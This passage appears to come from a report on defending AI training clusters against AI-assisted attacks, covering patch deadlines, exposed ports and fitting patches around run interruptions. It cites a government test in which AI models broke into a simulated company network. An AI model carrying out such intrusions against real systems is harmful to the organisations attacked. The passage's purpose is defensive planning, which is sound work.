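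Attacks are also becoming cheap. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had three models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. At the A100 prices quoted earlier, that is enough to rent the 1,024 GPUs in a 128-node cluster for about three minutes. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had no defenders watching it, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, so a well-monitored cluster should be harder to break into. But the NCSC expects openly available models to reach similar ability during 2027.

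The NCSC now advises organizations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, attributes CISA's three-day patching limit partly to attackers' use of AI. Ordinary practice is far slower. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites coverage of Verizon's annual breach report, which put the median time to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using at 43 days, up from 32. Even if this second-hand figure were double the true one, most organizations would miss both targets by weeks.

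Operators of a cluster should first secure the ports that outsiders can reach, such as those for a dashboard, a login machine or users' prompts. Taking a port off the internet is often faster than patching the software behind it, and CISA's directive accepts this as an alternative. It is also the only quick remedy for behaviour that the developers consider intended, such as PyTorch's unauthenticated remote calls.

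Patching the nodes means interrupting the run, which operators dislike, but large runs stop often anyway. If interruptions occurred at the same rate per GPU as in Meta's Llama 3 run, a run on 1,024 GPUs would stop about once every two days. An operator with a patched image ready could start it at the next interruption and usually meet a three-day deadline with little extra downtime. Even a deliberate half-hour stop would use only 512 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,500 to $2,000 at A100 prices.

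Teams are reluctant to change versions of PyTorch or NCCL in the middle of a run because a new version can change the results slightly or break something. Copying only the security fix into the old version would avoid most of that risk, but somebody has to prepare and test the patched version before the next flaw is announced.
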